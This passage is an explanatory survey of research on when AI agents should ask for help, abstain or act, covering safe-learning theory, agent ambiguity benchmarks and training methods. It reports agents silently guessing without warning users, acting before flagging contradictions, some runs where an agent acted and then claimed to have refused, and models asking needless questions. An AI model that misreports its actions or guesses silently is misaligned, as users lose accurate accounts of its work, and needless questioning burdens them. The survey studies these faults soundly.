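A robot could also ask what to *do*, which doesn't require a list of goals. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for the right action in its current situation, and whether it can avoid irreparable mistakes while asking less and less often.

Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of these probabilities at each step. A low average risk isn't enough, since an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand steps. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's. They want both regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks to approach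 zero as T grows.

They first prove that this is impossible in general. If the safe action can change often enough from one small range of situations to the next, an agent learns nothing about the other ranges from an answer in one of them. An agent that seldom asks must then guess in most ranges, and in the worst case it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

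The positive result needs two main assumptions. One is that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known set that is simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions, where mistakes are recoverable. The other is *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(x, advice for x) − μ(x, advice for x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

The agent predicts what the mentor would do. If the mentor has recommended that action in a situation within distance ε of the current one, the agent takes it, and otherwise it asks. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. Learning keeps the number of wrong predictions low, and each one adds at most L × ε to the risk, so the total risk can approach zero. A smaller ε makes the agent safer, but it has to ask more often because more situations count as unfamiliar.

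Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that have to earn rewards in a world where an action can have permanent effects. Without help, such an agent may face two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way to tell which is which. With a mentor, both its total shortfall in reward and its number of questions can grow more slowly than T. If n numbers describe a situation, both grow roughly like

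T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

For a million steps and n = 1, this gives about 32,000 questions, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors. For n = 10 it gives more than 500,000, so the agent would still ask at more than half of the steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is barely noticeable when n is large and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could help a lot.

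They also state that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The agent has to measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is, which is a major unsolved problem, and it has to observe the whole state of the world. The mentor has to answer before the agent acts. The missing-goal problem also returns in a new form, because the guarantee doesn't apply if the mentor's real policy lies outside the known set.

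The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor. If the mentor always fetches an unnecessary plate, an agent that learns to do the same has no regret. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) lets an agent try to do better than its mentors and return control to one of them when its uncertainty suggests that trying is risky. In the long run, its average reward is at least as good as the best mentor's. The paper also proves that if an event is simple enough to describe, the agent's own optimizing policy won't cause it before a mentor has. Researchers still need a version of this agent that a real computer can run, as they do for the earlier pessimistic agent it resembles.

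### When nobody is there to answer

A robot may have no mentor to ask, or may share one with many other robots. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain instead of asking. In each situation, the agent either follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can do unlimited harm, or abstains and earns 0. The agent can rely on the existing policy to work well in familiar situations, and on its results to change gradually as situations become less familiar.

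The agent stays within a trusted region of fairly familiar situations and acts there unless the evidence already shows that acting is harmful. If its situations are independent draws from a fixed source, its average regret approaches zero. Liaw and Plaut also prove that some caution is necessary, because an agent that acts at the first step whatever it sees can have an infinite expected loss if situations can be unfamiliar enough.

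But caution doesn't help if every situation is very unfamiliar. The agent learns nothing by abstaining, and it can't safely try anything, so no algorithm can guarantee good results. The method also needs a safe way to do nothing. A table-setting robot can leave the plate in the cupboard and wait for the host to come home, but a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation.

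## Whether language-model agents ask when it matters

The robots discussed so far started with a list of candidate goals. An agent built on a language model, a program that learned to write by processing large amounts of text, usually starts with an instruction in ordinary words and a set of tools. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a travel-booking agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Suppose the next departure has only aisle seats left. The user may care more about the new time or more about the window seat. The agent can book an aisle seat without mentioning it, take the narrowest reading and leave the old booking alone, refuse the request, or ask the user.

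This resembles the choice between the bowl and the plate, but a language model has no explicit belief that assigns a probability to each reading, so a designer can't apply the belief-weighted rule or calculate a threshold. The designer could ask the model for probabilities, but its actions need not follow from the numbers it gives.

The request also has more possible readings than anyone can list. The user may have a limit on the fare, for example, or a reason to avoid a particular airport. "Obey the strictest candidate" therefore has no definite meaning, because almost any action the agent could take would violate some far-fetched reading.

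Researchers get around this by starting with a clear instruction, which they treat as what the user wanted, and removing or changing one detail. They then check whether the agent asks. Because the ambiguity is artificial, the error rates below don't show how often agents misread ordinary requests.

### What developers want

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic treats over-caution and needless refusals as risks just as real as causing harm. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for alternatives, such as asking a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that are easy to see and reverse. It wants more care before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

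OpenAI gives similar advice in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The model should weigh how serious a wrong assumption would be against the burden of another question. It should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear to attempt with confidence.

This roughly amounts to weighing the benefit of asking against the burden of the question. Trying first makes sense for a draft email, which the user can correct, but much less sense for cancelling a flight.

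### Silent guesses and needless questions

In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice that a data-analysis task lacks a crucial detail. One original task was to predict bicycle rentals, listed in a column called "count". They renamed the column "val_1", added a plausible decoy column called "val_2", and told the agent to predict "value". They changed 51 tasks this way. In another 61, they left the target alone but removed the explanation of how answers would be scored, so the agent might not know whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

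Five agents, built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the 51 tasks. At most 4% of their final answers contained a warning the user could have acted on, even though some agents had acknowledged the ambiguity in their working.

The researchers designed the false column so that nothing would reveal which column was right, so the error rates don't reflect poor reasoning about the data. An agent that always chose "val_1" would have been wrong in 39% of the tasks, about as often as the best agent. The agents failed by not telling the user they were guessing. Acting cautiously couldn't have helped, because the two candidates conflict.

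The researchers then let each agent ask one short question, which another language model answered truthfully. Wrong-column submissions fell to between 2% and 24%. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 with the original instructions, 0.32 with the ambiguous ones, and 0.52 when it could ask.

How often the agents asked questions depended on how the prompt described asking. With a permissive prompt, they asked on most of the ambiguous tasks but also on many clear ones. In the column tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions were about style. In the scoring tasks, 85% of Gemini 3 Flash's needless questions were requests for things the answering model wasn't allowed to provide, such as modelling advice.

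A conservative prompt cut needless questions but also useful ones. When the scoring rule was missing, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5% of tasks and GPT-5.4 never asked. Both nearly always used a default instead.

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that no combination of model and prompt they tried asks reliably. This holds across both sets of tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to asking reliably in the column tasks. With the conservative prompt, it asked in 94% of the ambiguous tasks and in none of the clear ones. This may be because two columns with meaningless names are easier to notice than a missing sentence.

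Letting agents ask questions also didn't fix every failure. Without the scoring rule, some agents made no real attempt and submitted a copied baseline or the same prediction for every case. GPT-5.4 Nano did this in 49% of the scoring tasks when it couldn't ask and in 46% when it could.

### Knowing when not to act

Liu and colleagues tested restraint more broadly with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask about the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. The agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the detail and acts on each task with probability a passes a(1 − a) of the pairs on average, which is at most a quarter.

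On average, the 17 models tested were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out, but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. They passed 45.7% of the pairs. Carrying out one task of a pair correctly also did not predict holding back on the other (the correlation within each model averaged −0.10).

The two best models had almost identical scores but different strengths.

| | Pairs passed | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should hold back |
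|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 76.5% | 79.0% |

Whether Opus or Gemini is preferable depends on the stakes. Let p now be the share of tasks on which the agent should hold back, D the loss when it fails to hold back, and c the loss when it fails at a task it should carry out. Compared with Gemini, Opus avoids an extra loss of 0.136 × pD per task on average but incurs an extra loss of 0.14 × (1 − p)c. Because the two coefficients are nearly equal, Opus is better roughly when pD > (1 − p)c, the same condition that determined whether the robot should fetch the plate. If the agent should hold back on one task in twenty, Opus is better only if a wrong action is at least about twenty times as bad as a failed task.

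Liu and colleagues found little sign that a larger D makes agents more careful, as it should. The models correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only require a report. These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's advice about destructive actions, although sending an email and deleting a file are not equally serious.

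Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took the action and then claimed to have refused. When the problem emerged only during the task and the agent failed to stop, it had already seen the warning sign in 74% of cases, so more information would often not have helped.

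Across generations, the Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by judging more accurately when to hold back. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

Liu and colleagues count a refusal and a question as equally correct, although a refusal leaves the user's task undone and a question may allow the agent to finish it.

### What each question adds

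In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much questions help in long tasks, such as repairing software or combining several online tools. They removed one or two pieces of information from clear instructions and ran agents on the results to see whether the missing pieces mattered. Of the 285 variants they kept, the agents failed every time on 121, had mixed results on 94, and reliably worked out what was missing in the other 70, where a question would have had no value.

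On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every original task at least once in three attempts. With information missing, it solved 47% of the tasks, and 78% when it could ask a simulated user. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts and Sonnet in 73%, and Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question.

In software repair, asking questions often helped. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet asked in 11% and its score stayed at 79%.

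Pu and colleagues measure how efficiently an agent asks by its gain per question. This measure can favor an agent that asks too little, because such an agent may ask only the most obviously useful questions. On a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.24 points per question and GPT-5.2 gained 0.04, but GPT-5.2's success rate rose more, by 6.5 points compared with Gemini's 4.8. Someone deciding whether to let an agent ask more needs to know how much another question would help.

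One experiment by Pu and colleagues allows a rough estimate. They gave Sonnet the tool-use tasks with different notes about the user's availability and recorded how much asking questions raised its average score.

| Note about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
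| Working on other things, but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

With the busy user, a gain of 16.7 points over 300 attempts is equivalent to about 50 fully completed attempts, or one for every two and a half questions. Removing the note added 62 questions and the equivalent of 20 completed attempts, or about three questions for each. Telling the agent that the user was waiting added another 80 questions but the equivalent of only seven completed attempts, or almost twelve questions for each. The differences between the last three rows are small enough to be partly luck. Still, a user who would answer three questions to get one more task completed, but not twelve, should probably leave the note out.

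The agent also chose fairly sensibly when to ask. It asked 0.99 questions per attempt when the information was essential and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when it could do without the information and the user was busy. So prompts can convey to some extent how disruptive a question would be, even though the permissive and conservative prompts in Ambig-DS worked badly.

### Noticing is not the same as asking

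A model may fail to ask for clarification even when it can recognize that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most of the models recognized between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when given only the questions, they nearly always answered. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

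It may be too generous to say the models knew which questions were ambiguous. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success may come from a general tendency to say "ambiguous". The researchers also prompted the models to answer directly, which does little to encourage questions. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also no longer recent.

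Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied models with the opposite fault, asking when the request is clear. Their agent receives a one-line request, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items, and must either act on one item or ask a question. Each request has a clear version and an ambiguous version that differ only in the list. Models from four families asked a question on roughly 84% to 90% of the clear requests. Phi-4, from a fifth family, did so on roughly 36%.

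To find out why, the researchers trained two simple classifiers on the models' activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) just before the reply. One classifier predicted whether the model was about to ask a question, and the other whether the request was ambiguous. In the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral models, the activations indicated a clear request even when the model then asked a question. In Phi-4, the activations before a needless question were much closer to the boundary between clear and ambiguous, so its over-asking may come from uncertainty about the request.

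A classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also pushed the activations further towards "clear" in two model families. This removed at most one of 74 needless questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. When they instead pushed the activations associated with asking towards those associated with acting, 72% to 100% of the needless questions turned into actions, depending on the family.

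In the decision rules described earlier, the agent's belief determines what it does. These models contain something like a belief about whether the request is clear, but in the two families where the researchers tested the connection, changing that belief barely affected whether the model asked. Training such a model to recognize ambiguity better would therefore probably not stop its needless questions.

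Telling Qwen not to ask unnecessary questions didn't stop them either. A simulated supervisor had to intervene more often in all three runs, in one case 80 times instead of 67 in 200 requests. The researchers then changed the model's activations only when its internal state indicated a clear request and it was about to ask anyway, which reduced the 67 interventions to 9. With ambiguous requests, the model acted without asking slightly more often, 11 times instead of 8 in about 100.

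These were small models in a very simple environment. Only five of the thirteen model families the researchers considered were suitable, because the study required models that asked needless questions but also sometimes acted directly. The large commercial models in the other tests may work differently.

### Training a model to ask

Developers may have unintentionally discouraged chatbots from asking questions. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) criticizes training chatbots on people's ratings of single replies. A rater who compares a direct answer with a question sees the inconvenience of the question but not the better answer it would lead to. Consistent with this explanation, GPT-4 mostly answered directly even when a request lacked crucial details.

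Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, propose a training method called CIGAsk that gives questions credit of their own. In one of their examples, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model may put questions to a simulated user, who knows which year is meant, before it answers. Its reward is

reward = quality of the final answer + 0.3 × information gain of each question + bonus

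The information gain measures how much the user's reply helps to predict the correct answer, y*:

information gain = log P(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y* | conversation without the reply)

Li and colleagues call this gain "counterfactual" because the second term is calculated from the same conversation without the reply. Suppose the model asks which year the user means, and the reply raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.2 to 0.8. The gain is log 4, or about 1.39, so the question earns about 0.42. A vague request for more context might only lead the user to repeat the original question, and the request would then earn almost nothing. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 so that one question can't dominate the training.

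Information gain rewards a model for asking good questions, but it can't teach a model that never asks. The bonus deals with the decision to ask:

| | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

If q is the probability that the query is ambiguous, the expected bonus is 0.3q − 0.3(1 − q) for asking and −0.3q for answering directly, so asking is better when q is above 1/3. This threshold is the same whether the question is about a film or a dose of medicine. A developer who wants the model to consider the stakes would have to change the relative sizes of these rewards.

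During training, the model attempts each query five times, and the algorithm reinforces what the model did in the attempts that scored above the average of the five. The algorithm credits each information gain to the question that produced it, but applies the bonus and the final-answer score to the whole attempt.

Li and colleagues trained two models. In a financial test, the larger one, with seven billion parameters, asked a clarifying question for 87% of the ambiguous queries and 26% of the clear ones. When they removed the bonus, it asked for only 17% of the ambiguous queries. When they removed the information gain instead, it still asked for 76%, but the answers it gave after asking were less accurate.

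The probabilities in the formula come from a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. When Li and colleagues took them from the model being trained instead, it asked about only 23% of the ambiguous queries, and its answers became less accurate. They suggest that the reward drifts when a model scores its own questions.

Although the model asks questions on only 26% of clear queries, around 61% of its questions would concern clear queries, because only about 16% of the queries in this collection are ambiguous. The method also needs someone to label each training query as clear or ambiguous, and Li and colleagues report a single training run for each setting.

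Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, apply a similar idea to agents that use tools, in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. They leave the agent unchanged and train a small separate model to ask questions on its behalf. After each tool call, this model reads the conversation and the tool's output, then either asks the user something or stays silent. Its reward for asking question Q and receiving answer A is

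reward = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

Here x is the conversation so far, G is a written statement of what the user really wants, and L is the length of that statement in tokens, the pieces of words a language model processes. Dividing by L prevents long goals from producing larger rewards than short ones. If the model stays silent, the probability of G doesn't change, so the reward is 0. A pointless question can produce a negative reward, because the extra text makes the goal harder to predict.

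The formula has no term for the user's time, so it favors any question with a positive expected gain, however small. Both methods also reward information rather than its effect on the agent's choices. The two are closer in CIGAsk, which measures information about the final answer. Deng and colleagues measure information about the whole goal, so a question can earn a reward for revealing a detail that the agent would have got right anyway.

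This training works only if the simulated user is fairly unhelpful. If it revealed the goal in reply to any question, the model could earn the reward by asking vague ones. Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulated user that gives information only when the question is specific and relevant. Unlike Li and colleagues, they let the model in training supply the probabilities. They report that its reward rose steadily without collapsing, so a frozen copy may not always be necessary.

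The average success rate across five agents rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with the trained model, which asked 1.2 questions per task. With an untrained model more than four times as large, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the rate was 23.0%. Most of the improvement came from the airline tasks, although the training had used only shop tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the improvement there was fewer than three extra successes per agent.

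Even perfect questions would have helped some of these agents only slightly. The agent built on Qwen3-8B completed 15.4% of its tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% with the trained model's questions, and 18% when Deng and colleagues gave it the user's full intentions from the start. The questions therefore helped almost as much as full information did.
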